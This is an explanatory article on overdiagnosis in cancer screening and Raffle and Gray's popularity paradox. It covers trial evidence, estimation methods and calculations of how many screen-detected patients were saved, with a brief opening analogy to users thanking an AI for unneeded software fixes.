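# The popularity paradox of screening: why overdiagnosis wins gratitude, and whether AI systems can earn thanks the same way

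## What overdiagnosis is and what the popularity paradox says

Screening tests people without symptoms to find disease early. Some of the disease it finds is real but would never have caused symptoms or death in the person's lifetime, and diagnosing it is called overdiagnosis. The popularity paradox is the claim that this harm wins support for screening, because the more overdiagnosis a programme causes, the more people believe they owe it their health or life. The term comes from a 2007 handbook on screening, and most writing about it concerns cancer. A similar pattern could arise wherever people cannot see what would have happened without an intervention, such as when a user thanks an AI system for "fixing" software that already worked.

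From 1985, Japan screened babies at six months for neuroblastoma, a rare cancer of nerve cells, with a cheap urine test on a wet nappy. When the test was positive and doctors confirmed a tumour, they treated it, and the child was usually alive a few years later. Evans, Thornton and Chalmers (2011), in *Testing Treatments*, report that the programme found 337 cases in its first three years and that 97% of the children were alive in 1990.

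The outcome has three possible explanations that fit equally well. The test may have saved the child, as the parents will naturally think. Without the test, the tumour might have caused a visible swelling months later, still in time for treatment to work. Or it might have disappeared without treatment, as neuroblastomas sometimes do, and nobody would have known it was there.

*Overdiagnosis in Cancer* (Welch and Black, 2010) describes how some Japanese oncologists offered 17 couples the choice of watching their infant's tumour instead of treating it. Eleven couples accepted, and the cancer regressed without treatment in all 11 infants. The doctors made the offer only for small tumours that were not obviously doing damage, so the result doesn't show how often tumours regress in screened infants generally. After 20 years there was no evidence that the screening programme had reduced deaths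 from neuroblastoma, and Japan stopped it in 2004.

### Overdiagnosis and the terms around it

Screening means checking people who feel well for disease. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) distinguishes it from early diagnosis, which means recognising cancer promptly in people who already have symptoms. The ultrasound scan of the aorta that the UK offers men as they turn 65 is screening, but the same scan for a man who comes in with abdominal pain is not. Informal checks count too, so a doctor who feels a healthy patient's neck for lumps is screening for thyroid cancer.

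A false positive is a positive test result that follow-up shows to be wrong. For example, a woman has a suspicious mammogram, but a biopsy finds no cancer. She may have had some very bad weeks, but she learns that the alarm was false. In overdiagnosis, the biopsy correctly shows cancer, but people wrongly expect the tumour to go on to do harm because it is called "cancer". According to Welch and Black, the most familiar example is probably a small, low-grade prostate cancer in an elderly man who dies of something else before the tumour causes symptoms.

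Overtreatment is treatment that cannot help the person. Overdiagnosis usually leads to it, because doctors cannot tell at the time which tumours are harmless and so tend to treat them all. But either can occur without the other. *Focusing on overdiagnosis as a driver of too much medicine* (Brodersen, Kramer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a child who is overtreated with antibiotics for an earache without fever, with no screening involved. The 11 Japanese infants whose parents chose to wait were overdiagnosed with cancer but not overtreated.

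Lead time is how much earlier a diagnosis comes because of screening. Suppose a man's lung cancer would cause symptoms at 67, but a chest X-ray finds it at 64. The lead time is three years. If treatment at 64 works no better than treatment at 67, he knows about his cancer for three more years but lives no longer. Evans and colleagues describe something like this in studies of heavy smokers in the 1970s. X-rays found the cancers earlier, but the tumours had already spread, and there was no evidence of fewer deaths. The man in the example was not overdiagnosed, because his cancer would eventually have caused symptoms. An overdiagnosed cancer never would have, so without screening it would be found only if another test happened to detect it.

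Welch and Black estimated the benefits and harms for 1,000 fifty-year-old women who have a mammogram every year for ten years. One woman avoids a death from breast cancer, 2 to 10 are overdiagnosed and treated needlessly, 5 to 15 learn of a breast cancer earlier with no effect on their prognosis, and 200 to 500 have at least one false alarm. False alarms are the most common harm, but Welch and Black consider overdiagnosis arguably the most important, because the effects of a false alarm mostly pass, while a cancer diagnosis can affect a person's health, sense of well-being and access to insurance for life.

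### The reservoir and the test that reaches it

Overdiagnosis requires a stock of silent disease in the population, which Welch and Black call the disease reservoir, and some activity that detects it.

The reservoir exists because cancers grow at very different speeds. Some cause symptoms and death quickly, and others only after many years. Some grow so slowly that the person dies of something else first, and others never progress at all, because they outgrow their blood supply, the immune system contains them, or they were never aggressive. Detecting either of these last two kinds is overdiagnosis. But overdiagnosis also depends on the tumour's size at detection and the patient's risk of dying from other causes. Even a fast-growing cancer can be overdiagnosed if a test finds it when it is tiny, or in someone with little time left to live.

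Evidence on the size of the reservoir comes from autopsies of people who died of other causes. Welch and Black used two such series, one of 525 American men who died in accidents and one of 212 Greek men, to estimate that 30% to 70% of men over 60 have a detectable prostate cancer. In Finland, pathologists cut the thyroid glands from 101 autopsies into slices 2.5 millimetres apart and found at least one papillary carcinoma, a common type of thyroid cancer, in 36%. Many of the tumours were smaller than the gap between slices, so the pathologists reasoned that they were missing some and concluded that the figure would approach 100% with thin enough slices.

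Welch and Black compared these shares with the lifetime risk that the cancer kills or spreads to other organs. If *a* is the share of people who carry the cancer and *b* is that risk, then (*a* − *b*)/*a* is the share of the reservoir that would be overdiagnosed if tests found all of it. With the low estimate for prostate cancer, *a* is 30% and *b* is 4%, so the share is (30 − 4)/30, or 87%.

| Cancer | Population | Share carrying the cancer (*a*) | Lifetime risk of death or metastatic disease (*b*) | Overdiagnosis if tests found the whole reservoir |
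|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | Men over 60 | 30–70% | 4% | 87–94% |
| Thyroid | Adults aged 50–70 | 36–100% | 0.1% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Breast | Women aged 40–70 | 7–39% | 4% | 43–90% |

These figures are crude. No screening programme finds the whole reservoir, so the last column shows what is possible, not what happens in practice. The range for breast cancer is especially wide, partly because some investigators examined fewer than ten slices per breast and others more than 200, and partly because pathologists differ over which small abnormalities to call cancer. If screening did find the whole reservoir, though, the estimates would be too low. Some lethal cancers start after the examination and were never part of the reservoir, so subtracting all of *b* subtracts too much.

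A reservoir does no harm until people are tested. The amount found then depends on how many people have tests and how small an abnormality the tests can detect. When Japanese investigators first screened a population with spiral CT, a detailed form of X-ray scanning, they found almost ten times as much lung cancer as chest X-rays had found there. By the end of the three-year programme, the detection rate was about 11 per 1,000 both in smokers and in people who had never smoked. Smokers are at least 15 times as likely to die of lung cancer, so if the scans had been finding mainly dangerous tumours, they should have found far more of them in smokers.

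Screening is the most obvious way to find disease in the reservoir, but doctors also find it by accident. Scans for unrelated complaints turn up small kidney tumours, and kidney cancer diagnoses in the United States almost doubled over 30 years without systematic screening, while the death rate stayed stable. Overdiagnosis also happens with conditions other than cancer. *Improving Quality by Doing Less*, an editorial for family physicians, gives the example of blood clots in the lung. Diagnoses rose from 62.1 to 112.3 per 100,000 adults as scans picked up ever smaller clots, while deaths barely changed, from 12.3 to 11.9.

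Screening can reduce the number of cancer diagnoses. Rates of cervical and colorectal cancer have fallen where screening is widespread, because doctors find and remove the abnormalities that come before cancer. Any overdiagnosis in these programmes is mostly of those abnormalities.

### Raffle and Gray's paradox

Angela Raffle and Muir Gray named the popularity paradox in *Screening: Evidence and Practice* (2007). In Welch and Black's version of the passage, screening becomes more popular as overdiagnosis increases, because there are "more people who feel they owe it their life".

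Both authors worked in British screening. Raffle was a public health consultant with the National Health Service's screening programmes. From 1996 to 2007, Gray was programmes director of the UK National Screening Committee, which advises on what the service should screen for. Gray suggested the book in 2001 as one "for everyone involved in screening", according to Public Health England's *Updated screening book launched* (2019). Its preface contains the much-quoted line "All screening programmes do harm. Some do good as well". The second edition, Raffle, Mackie and Gray's *Screening* (2019), keeps the paradox. Its chapter *What screening does* explains the paradox through breast screening and treats some overdiagnosis as inevitable even in a high-quality programme. Precursors of the idea include a cycle that Black and Welch described in 1993 and Ransohoff and colleagues' 2002 account of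 prostate screening in terms of reinforcement.

Spelled out, the paradox is a loop with five links:

1. More people without symptoms have tests, or the tests become more sensitive.
2. The tests reach further into the reservoir and find more harmless disease.
3. The people with this disease do well, since it was never going to hurt them.
4. They and their families credit the test and are grateful for it.
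5. Other people hear of them and want the test too, which leads back to more testing.

Trials and autopsies bear on the second of these links. The third is close to true by definition, because it concerns patients who had nothing that needed curing. Brodersen and colleagues put "cured" in quotation marks when describing them. Treatment can still leave these patients worse off, for example with incontinence or impotence after prostate surgery, but they do not die of the disease they feared.

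The fourth and fifth links concern what people believe and do, and authors often assert them without measuring them. In *Should the NHS stop screening patients for cancer?*, the physician Phil Whitaker (2026) writes that no one with a screen-detected cancer ever suspects overdiagnosis and that such patients conclude they were "incredibly lucky". This is a clinician's observation, and "no one" is a strong claim. In *The paradox of popularity in mammography screening and quaternary prevention*, Tesser (2023) describes much the same cycle but presents it as a hypothesis, and found no studies of what health professionals learn about mammography from clinical experience.

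Demand for screening is high. In *Evolving attitudes towards cancer screening*, a UK survey of 603 people, 93% thought routine cancer screening was almost always a good idea. When asked about cancers that grow too slowly to be likely to cause problems, 75% said they would want a test for one, though only 51% had heard of such cancers before. The survey shows that people want the tests that feed the loop, but not that grateful patients created this demand, since people might simply find early detection sensible.

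The meaning of the name has also shifted slightly. Brodersen and colleagues use it for a cycle driven largely by statistics, in which overdiagnosis improves survival figures and raises the count of new cases, so that screening looks effective and the disease looks more common. That cycle could operate even if every patient kept quiet, whereas Raffle and Gray's version depends on people who feel that screening saved them.

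Both versions of the paradox can hold even when screening works. *Screening and overdiagnosis* (Bulliard and Chiolero, 2015) points out that overdiagnosis occurs even in screening of proven efficacy. A large European trial of the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, found 20% fewer deaths from the disease in the screened group, along with 34 extra prostate cancers diagnosed per 1,000 men screened. Some of the men who credit the test with saving them are therefore right, and their gratitude can sustain the loop along with that of the overdiagnosed. The paradox cannot show that a programme is useless, but it gives a reason to discount popularity as evidence for or against it.

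Parents can be equally thankful for a screening programme that works and one that does not. Newborn screening for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that causes irreversible brain damage unless the child follows a special diet, clearly helps the children it identifies. Japan's neuroblastoma screening programme also had thriving survivors. The problem with neuroblastoma screening emerged when studies in Canada and Germany compared outcomes in screened and unscreened children. The studies, which covered about three million children in total, detected no benefit and found that some infants had undergone surgery and chemotherapy they did not need.

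## Why no patient can tell that they were overdiagnosed

No parent, and no doctor looking at one child, could have discovered the problem with neuroblastoma screening, because doing so required knowing what would have happened to the same child without the test. Once treatment starts, nobody can observe that.

### Four groups of patients

People with a screen-detected cancer fall into four groups, depending on what would have happened if they had skipped the test.

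| Group | With screening | Without screening |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by early detection | Treatment works | Later diagnosis, then death from the cancer |
| Curable either way | Treatment works | Later diagnosis, and treatment still works |
| Not saved | Death from the cancer despite treatment | Death from the cancer |
| Overdiagnosed | Treatment, and no death from the cancer | No symptoms and no death from the cancer |

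Patients and doctors see only what happened with screening. Suppose Anna, Beth and Carol all had surgery for breast cancer after a mammogram, and all are well ten years later. Without screening, Anna would have died of her tumour. Beth would have felt a lump two years later and recovered just as well. Carol would have died of a heart attack at 80 without ever knowing she had a tumour. All three have a pathology report with the word "cancer" on it. Neither they nor their surgeon can tell which of them was overdiagnosed, because the operation removed the tumours before anyone could see how they would have developed. Welch and Black's estimates for mammography imply that women like Carol outnumber women like Anna.

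According to Welch and Black, overdiagnosis can be proved in one person only if that person is never treated and then dies of something else. Hardly anyone meets both conditions, since doctors treat almost everyone. The Japanese infants whose tumours regressed while their parents waited are a rare exception. More often, doctors collect suggestive evidence, and treatment then prevents them from collecting the rest. In one series of 53 solid kidney tumours, investigators measured each tumour on CT scans at least twice before surgeons removed the kidney. Twenty-one tumours were taking more than two years to double in volume, and seven were shrinking. Those seven patients had unusually good grounds for suspecting that they didn't need the operation, but once they'd had it, nobody could find out whether they had needed it.

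Whether a patient was overdiagnosed depends on how long she lives as well as on her tumour. *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* defines a person as overdiagnosed if the lead time is longer than the time from the screen diagnosis until death. Say a mammogram finds a cancer in a woman of 70 that would have caused symptoms at 82, so the lead time is 12 years. She was overdiagnosed if she dies of a stroke at 78 but not if she lives to 90, although the tumour is the same in both cases. To classify her, a doctor would need to know both the lead time and her remaining lifespan. Her remaining lifespan is unknown while she is alive, and treatment prevents anyone from observing when symptoms would have begun.

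Cases like hers may be the majority. Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*, estimated that about 60% of overdiagnosed breast cancers are progressing, but in women who will die of something else before symptoms appear. The rest would never progress. At a first mammogram at 50, most overdiagnosis comes from tumours that would never progress, while at 74 more than three quarters comes from progressing tumours in women who would die of something else first.

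### Missed cancers have a name and a date

When screening misses a dangerous cancer, the patient eventually finds out. Ryser and colleagues used the records of 35,986 American women, who had 718 breast cancers. Screening detected 645. The other 73 were interval cancers, which are found outside screening, typically after a mammogram that seemed clear. Some were already there at the time of the mammogram, and others grew later. Anyone with access to the records can count these cancers, because the records contain the dates of each woman's last mammogram and her diagnosis.

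Nobody could count the overdiagnosed women in the same records, so the researchers estimated their number with a mathematical model of how often tumours start, how long they remain symptomless, how many never progress and how many a mammogram detects. They fitted the model to the pattern of screen-detected and interval cancers, then used life tables to account for the risk of dying of other causes. For women screened every two years from 50 to 74, they estimated that 15.4% of screen-detected cancers are overdiagnosed (95% interval 9.4% to 26.5%).

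At the 15.4% rate, about 100 of the 645 screen-detected cancers would be overdiagnosed, which is more than the 73 interval cancers. This comparison is rough, because the rate is for a full screening programme and half the women in the records had only one mammogram. A radiologist could check the earlier images of the interval cancers for mistakes, but couldn't learn from the overdiagnosed cases in the same way because nobody can identify them.

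### How overdiagnosis becomes visible in groups

In a randomised trial, chance decides who is offered screening, so the control group shows roughly what would have happened to the screened group as a whole without screening.

During the trial, the screened group will have more diagnosed cancers. This alone doesn't prove overdiagnosis, because screening finds cancers earlier. After screening stops, the control group should start to catch up as its cancers cause symptoms. The totals should end up equal if every cancer found by screening would eventually have caused symptoms. An excess that persists for long enough consists of cancers that would never have done so.

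The Malmö trial of mammography in Sweden shows the arithmetic, which Welch and Black set out in these steps:

1. After ten years of the trial, the screened group had 741 breast cancers and the control group had 591, an excess of 150.
2. Over the next 15 years, the excess narrowed to 115. The 35 cancers that made up the difference had only been found early.
3. The remaining 115 suggest overdiagnosis. As a share of all 741 cancers in the screened group, that is 16%.
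4. Only a screen-detected cancer can be overdiagnosed, and screening had detected about 477 of the 741. As a share of those, it is 24%.

The trial does not show which 115 women were overdiagnosed. Each of the 477 has about a one in four chance of being among them.

The same method found overdiagnosis in lung cancer, which most people think of as fast and lethal. In a Mayo Clinic trial of chest X-rays and sputum tests, the screened group had 143 lung cancers after six years and the control group had 87. The control group narrowed the gap by ten cancers over the next five years, but no further in another 16 years of follow-up. That left an excess of 46 in the screened group, or 51% of the 90 cancers that screening had detected.

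The method depends on keeping the control group unscreened, because if both groups are tested, harmless cancers turn up in both and the excess shrinks. It also depends on waiting long enough, because an early count includes both overdiagnosed cancers and cancers that would have surfaced later without screening. Few trials do both. Voss, Krag and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of overdiagnosis in randomised trials of cancer screening*, re-analysed 19 trials and rated only Malmö at low risk of bias on every criterion. Using slightly different figures from that trial, they estimated that 28% of screen-detected breast cancers were overdiagnosed, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 4% to 52%.

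Norwegian researchers looked for evidence that some breast cancers disappear on their own. They compared women invited for three mammograms over six years with similar women invited for just one, at the end of an earlier six-year period. If tumours never went away, the single mammogram should have found nearly everything that had built up by then. But the women invited three times had 22% more invasive breast cancer, which might mean some tumours regress if they aren't detected. *Non-progressive breast carcinomas detected at mammography screening* gives another possible explanation, that many women were taking menopausal hormones when screening began, which could have raised their risk of cancer.

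Without a trial, researchers can compare how diagnoses of a disease and deaths from it change over time. Diagnoses of thyroid cancer in the United States rose from 4.9 to 10.6 per 100,000 people between 1975 and 2005, while the death rate barely changed. Almost all the extra tumours were smaller than two centimetres. In oesophageal adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the gullet, diagnoses and deaths rose together, as expected if more people are really getting a dangerous disease.

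The death rate could also have stayed flat if dangerous thyroid cancer became more common while treatment improved just enough to offset the extra deaths, but Welch and Black think this is unlikely. The two trends would have had to match for 30 years, and Welch and Black know of no new thyroid cancer treatment that could have prevented the extra deaths. The trends for breast and prostate cancer are much harder to interpret, because deaths from both have fallen and better treatment and screening could each have contributed.

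### Why estimates for breast screening range from under 10% to about 50%

*Absolute numbers of lives saved and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* (Duffy, Tabar and colleagues, 2010) reported that published estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening ranged from less than 10% of diagnosed tumours to around 50%. The range has not narrowed much since. Some of the variation comes from real differences between programmes, such as the age of the women, but much of it comes from how researchers calculate overdiagnosis.

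The Malmö researchers originally reported 10% overdiagnosis because they divided the excess by all the cancers in their follow-up, including those diagnosed long after screening had stopped. *Quantifying and monitoring overdiagnosis in cancer screening* (Carter, Coletti and Harris, 2015) points out that with this denominator, the percentage falls as researchers keep counting new cancers. One trial has produced at least four estimates, this 10% and the 16%, 24% and 28% above, without any dispute over whether screening found extra cancers. *Overdetection of Breast Cancer* remarks that researchers who want to accentuate the effect tend to pick the smallest denominator, and those who want to play it down tend to pick the largest.

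Two common measures of overdiagnosis also divide the extra cancers by different totals. Suppose screened women have 150 cancers for every 100 in unscreened women. The 50 extra cancers are 50% of the unscreened total but 33% of the screened total, and researchers may report either figure as the rate of overdiagnosis. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* favors the second measure because it gives the probability that a diagnosed woman's cancer is one of the extra ones.

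Estimates of overdiagnosis depend partly on the length of follow-up. In England, from 1989 to 2003, women aged 45 to 64 had 25,042 more breast cancers than Duffy and colleagues expected from earlier trends. If the study had stopped at age 64, all of these extra cancers might have counted as overdiagnosis. But women aged 65 and over had 18,981 fewer than expected, apparently because screening had found many of their cancers earlier. The net excess was therefore 6,061 cancers.

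This correction is needed, but it depends on a guess about how many cancers there would have been without screening. Most of the deficit was in women over 70, for whom the researchers had projected about 185,000 cases. If that projection was just 5% too high, the net excess would be about 15,000 instead of 6,000.

Researchers who can't wait decades for cancers to surface in the control group have to allow for lead time by estimating how many of the cancers found by screening would have surfaced later. Some use models, as Ryser and colleagues did, and these usually give lower estimates of overdiagnosis than direct counts of excess cancers.

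Each side has a reasonable objection to the other's method. The modellers argue that direct counts are too high except under conditions that rarely hold in practice. Carter and colleagues reply that models depend on assumptions about how screen-detected cancers behave if left alone, which nobody has observed. They also describe a circular error. When researchers estimate the average lead time from data that include overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused symptoms, the estimate is too long, and the model then attributes too much of the excess to early detection. They judged 15 of the 21 modelling studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias, because those studies lacked a proper test of how much their results changed with uncertain inputs.

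A study of screening in Stockholm, *Overdiagnosis in the population-based organized breast cancer screening program*, estimated overdiagnosis at 0.43%. It counted only invasive cancers that would never progress, so it left out every woman whose cancer was growing but who would have died of something else first.

It also left out ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. DCIS makes up about a fifth of screen-detected breast cancers in the American data, and much of it may never become invasive. In *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition*, Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2025) ran one model of Dutch screening under different definitions of overdiagnosis, and the share of DCIS that was overdiagnosed ranged from 18% to 94%.

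The researchers' preferred estimate of DCIS overdiagnosis was 20%. It rose to 74% when they counted only screen-detected DCIS and ignored DCIS that would have surfaced later, through symptoms or as invasive cancer. That method counts nearly everything screening finds as harmless, and the researchers regard the higher figure as an overestimate. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* describes a related model in which the length of follow-up had a much smaller effect. Overdiagnosis of DCIS fell from 27.0% after two years to 19.6% after 25 years.

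### The best recent estimates

Four studies from 2022 to 2026 deserve the most weight, though they do not all measure the same thing. The first is the American model, and the second is a pooled estimate from the trials that Voss and colleagues considered more reliable. The third, *Estimating Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis After Screening Mammography Among Older Women* (2023), compared women over 70 who kept having mammograms with women who stopped. The fourth, *Long-term effectiveness and overdiagnosis in the NHS breast screening programme* (Dibden, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), followed 2.5 million women in England and Wales for up to 33 years.

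| Study | Women | What the percentage measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryser and colleagues | US, screened every two years from 50 to 74 | Share of screen-detected cancers | 15.4% (9.4–26.5%) |
| Voss and colleagues | Participants in the more reliable trials | Share of screen-detected cancers | 27% (8–45%) |
| *Estimating Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis After Screening Mammography Among Older Women* | US, aged 70–74, 75–84, and 85 or over | Share of all breast cancers in screened women | 31%, 47%, and up to 54% |
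| Dibden and colleagues | England and Wales, joined the study at 49–64 | Extra diagnoses compared with no screening | 2–4% |

The first two estimates use the same measure and their intervals overlap widely, so they don't really conflict. The figures for older women are higher, which is expected, since more of them will soon die of something else. These figures are also less certain, because women who keep going for mammograms at 80 may differ in health and breast cancer risk from those who stop.

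The British figure is much lower partly because its denominator includes all breast cancers over decades, many of them diagnosed after the women had left the programme. If a third of those cancers were screen-detected, for instance, a 4% excess would mean that about 12% of the screen-detected ones were overdiagnosed. The women also had older mammography, with one film image per breast, and Dibden and colleagues accept that today's more sensitive programme may overdiagnose slightly more.

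Much higher estimates are still published. *Age Limits of Breast Cancer Screening with Mammography*, a modelling study for German policymakers, puts overdiagnosis at 49–57% when DCIS is included, though its results are not directly comparable with those of empirical studies. For women aged 50 to 74, the better evidence supports a figure between one in ten and one in four screen-detected cancers, and the American estimate of about one in seven is a reasonable middle value.

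### The objection that overdiagnosis is a myth

Some doctors conclude from this uncertainty that overdiagnosis isn't real. *The myth of cancer overdiagnosis* (Grannis, 2026) opens with a quotation from the radiologist Daniel Kopans, who calls overdiagnosis a myth created by a few people who don't provide care for women with breast cancer. Grannis, a thoracic surgeon, presents the critics' best arguments.

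The strongest case for doubting overdiagnosis begins with the fact that nobody can point to a treated patient and show that she was overdiagnosed. Even researchers who warn about overdiagnosis admit that they can't tell whose cancer would have been deadly. Their only evidence is extra diagnoses in screened populations, but screening is expected to produce those at first because it finds cancers years early. Deaths from commonly screened cancers have also fallen since 1990. In 2007, Welch and other physicians suggested that up to 80% of lung cancers found by CT screening might be overdiagnosed, but the National Lung Screening Trial in the United States later found an excess of only 1%.

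The lack of an identifiable victim is the weakest argument for dismissing overdiagnosis, because it would count equally against the benefits of screening. Nobody can identify a woman whose life a mammogram saved, because she looks the same as a woman who would have survived without one. The best evidence that screening saves lives is a difference in deaths between the two groups in a trial. In Malmö, the screened group had 62 fewer breast cancer deaths and 115 extra cancers. Anyone who accepts the difference in deaths as evidence of lives saved needs a better reason to dismiss the extra cancers than that nobody can identify the overdiagnosed patients.

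Clinical experience doesn't help either. A doctor who has treated thousands of women with breast cancer has learned little about what those cancers would have done untreated. When doctors did leave tumours alone, in the Japanese infants, they saw individual cases of overdiagnosis at once.

Early detection explains some extra diagnoses, which is why the long follow-up matters. In Malmö, early detection accounted for 35 of the 150. Even if the other 115 cancers had lead times of more than 15 years, many women in their sixties will die of something else within that time, and those women were overdiagnosed by definition. Falling death rates don't rule out overdiagnosis, because a programme can save some women and overdiagnose others.

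The lung cancer figure comes from the National Lung Screening Trial, which gave its control group chest X-rays and so compared two kinds of screening. The Mayo trial suggests that X-rays find harmless cancers too, which would shrink the excess in the CT group. Voss and colleagues excluded the National Lung Screening Trial for this reason. In the more reliable trials with unscreened control groups, an average of 31% of the lung cancers found by CT were overdiagnosed, with an interval from 2% to 59%. Grannis is right that 80% was far too high, but the trial he cites can't show that the true figure is close to 1%.

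Grannis ends by acknowledging a "real risk of overdiagnosis", which seems to conflict with his title. His complaint about exaggerated estimates is fairer. Duffy and colleagues give the example of two researchers who found 57% more breast cancer than expected in the first seven years of the UK programme and attributed the whole excess to overdiagnosis. By that estimate, 36% of all breast cancers in the age group were overdiagnosed. Screening detected only 37% of the cancers in that group, so practically every cancer it found would have had to be harmless. Duffy and colleagues call this absurd, and they seem right.

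Critics are also right that when a harm is visible only in aggregates, its estimated size depends on the method used. Across the 19 trials that Voss and colleagues re-analysed, individual estimates of overdiagnosis ranged from minus 66% to 67%. A negative value can't be correct for tests that find cancer without preventing it, so chance or bias must have produced it.

Very large studies reduce the role of chance, but their results still need adjusting. Before any correction, women in the British cohort who attended screening had 48% more breast cancer diagnoses than uninvited women. But they were older on average, and researchers observed them in later years, when breast cancer was more common. After adjustment for age and calendar time, they had 1% fewer diagnoses than uninvited women. Women who accept an invitation also differ from those who decline, and correcting further for that gave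 an excess of 4% if 70% of women attended, or 2% if 81% did.

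## How many screen-detected patients had their lives saved

Their surgeon can't tell that Anna's mammogram saved her life while Carol's found a tumour that would never have harmed her. But researchers can estimate what share of women with screen-detected breast cancer had their lives saved by screening, by dividing the number of breast cancer deaths that screening prevents by the number of breast cancers it finds. Neither number requires an estimate of overdiagnosis, so disputes over how to measure it mostly don't affect the answer.

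### Welch and Frankel's calculation

Welch and Frankel (2011), in *Likelihood That a Woman With Screen-Detected Breast Cancer*, made this estimate from American cancer registry data. Their main example is a woman of 50. For 100,000 such women, the steps are:

1. Over the next ten years, 2,990 of them get a diagnosis of breast cancer, including DCIS.
2. Mammograms find 64% of breast cancers at this age, so about 1,910 women have a screen-detected cancer.
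3. Over 20 years, 990 of the 100,000 die of breast cancer. Screening was already common in the United States, so this is the number of deaths with screening.
4. If screening cuts deaths by 20%, then 990 is 80% of the number there would have been without it. That number is about 1,240 (990 ÷ 0.8).
5. Screening therefore prevents about 250 deaths, and 250 is 13% of 1,910.

On these assumptions, about one in eight women with a screen-detected cancer owes her life to the mammogram. The other 1,660 include women who would have recovered anyway, women with harmless tumours, and women who die of the cancer even though screening found it. The Los Angeles Times' article on the study, *Screening mammograms save fewer lives than you think*, left out this last group and described all the remaining women as having cancers that were just as treatable later or would not have killed them.

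The result depends mostly on how much screening reduces deaths, so Welch and Frankel tried values from 5% to 25%. The table shows what their method gives for each value for a woman of 50.

| Assumed cut in breast cancer deaths | Deaths without screening | Deaths prevented | Share of screen-detected women saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,040 | 50 | 3% |
| 10% | 1,100 | 110 | 6% |
| 15% | 1,160 | 170 | 9% |
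| 20% | 1,240 | 250 | 13% |
| 25% | 1,320 | 330 | 17% |

They repeated the calculation for women aged 40, 60 and 70. The share saved rose with age but stayed below 25% for every age and every assumed benefit.

Some of the other assumptions favour screening. Welch and Frankel count deaths for ten years after the ten years of screening end. If they had counted deaths for only five years afterwards, the 13% would have fallen to 9%. They also assume that every woman had mammograms. If only 70% had, the 990 deaths would reflect a smaller overall benefit, and the share saved would be about 8%.

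Other errors could make the estimate too low. The 64% comes from a survey that asked patients how their cancer was found. If the true figure were 50%, the share saved would be 17%. The method also assumes that breast cancer stays equally common over time, so it understates the benefit if the disease is becoming more common.

Welch and Frankel advise readers to look at the 5% and 10% rows and conclude that the real probability is likely "well below 10%". The trials that found 20% to 25% cuts in deaths were done more than 25 years earlier. Since then, women have started seeing doctors sooner about lumps, and treatment has improved, so early detection can prevent fewer deaths. These reasons are plausible, but the calculation cannot show which row is right, and some researchers think the cut in deaths is larger than any in the table.

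### The paradox in numbers

Suppose a more sensitive mammogram finds 500 extra cancers, all harmless, in the same 100,000 women. The 500 is an invented figure.

| | Original test | More sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a screen-detected cancer | 1,910 | 2,410 |
| Deaths prevented | 250 | 250 |
| Share of those women saved | 13% | 10% |
| Women the test did not save | 1,660 | 2,160 |

The new test is worse because it prevents no more deaths and leads 500 more women to have treatment they didn't need. But about a quarter more women can credit it with saving them. The extra 500 are also especially likely to be alive to say so, because their cancers were never going to kill them.

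In practice, a more sensitive test would probably catch some dangerous cancers too. To keep the share saved at 13%, the 500 extra diagnoses would have to prevent about 65 more deaths. If they prevented 30, the share would fall to 12% even though the new test saved more lives than the old one. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that a new test is a bad idea, but it does mean that each patient's claim to have been saved is less likely to be true.

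### Why Keen and Keen's estimate is lower

Keen and Keen (2009), in *What is the point*, had already estimated that mammography saves the lives of fewer than 5% of women with screen-detectable cancers. They used data from the same American registries but had a different way of estimating how many women would have died without screening. They started with the death rate from 1978 to 1980, before screening was widespread, and subtracted the part of the later improvement that a modelling study had attributed to better treatment.

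Without screening, about 8.8 of every 1,000 women aged 50 would die of breast cancer over 15 years. If screening cut these deaths by 20%, it would prevent 1.8 of them. Mammograms could detect about 41 cancers over the same period, so screening would save the lives of 4.3% of the women whose cancers it detected, or one in 23. With other ages and assumed benefits, the share ranged from 1.9% to 7.2%.

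Both calculations assume the same 20% cut in deaths. Much of the gap between 4.3% and 13% comes from timing. Keen and Keen count diagnoses and deaths over the same 15 years, which makes the share saved too low. If a mammogram in year 14 finds a cancer that would have killed the woman in year 20, they count her diagnosis but not the prevented death. They also count every cancer that mammograms could detect, which is more than mammograms find.

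Welch and Frankel avoid the timing problem by counting diagnoses for ten years and deaths for 20, but this creates an error in the other direction. Some women who die in the second decade were also diagnosed in that decade, so their cancers are missing from the 1,910. The calculation still counts similar deaths as prevented by screening. If screening cuts deaths by 20%, the true share probably lies between the two estimates.

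### Duffy's ratio of two lives saved to one overdiagnosis

Duffy and colleagues are much more favourable to screening. They found that it prevents between 2 and 2.5 deaths for every case it overdiagnoses.

Their first source was the Swedish Two-County trial. Among women aged 50 to 69 invited to screening, 201 died of breast cancer, compared with 325 expected from the death rate in the control group. The difference of 124 deaths came from about seven years of screening. Scaled up to 20 years, it amounts to 8.8 deaths prevented per 1,000 women screened, with 4.3 women overdiagnosed.

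The second source was national data for England, where breast cancer mortality fell 28% further in women aged 50 to 69, who were offered screening, than in younger and older women. Duffy and colleagues attributed this extra fall to screening. They estimated that for every 1,000 women screened for 20 years, screening prevented 5.7 deaths and 2.3 women were overdiagnosed.

Even by these figures, screening did not save most of the women diagnosed. Duffy and colleagues estimate that it saved 9% to 13% of all diagnosed cases. (They also summarise the Swedish result as two lives saved for every 11 cases, which would be 18%.) Those diagnosed cases include cancers that screening missed. If screening found 64% of the cancers, as in the American data, the 9% to 13% would become 14% to 20% of screen-detected cases. That is higher than Welch and Frankel's 13%, but not by much, considering how differently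 the two groups view screening.

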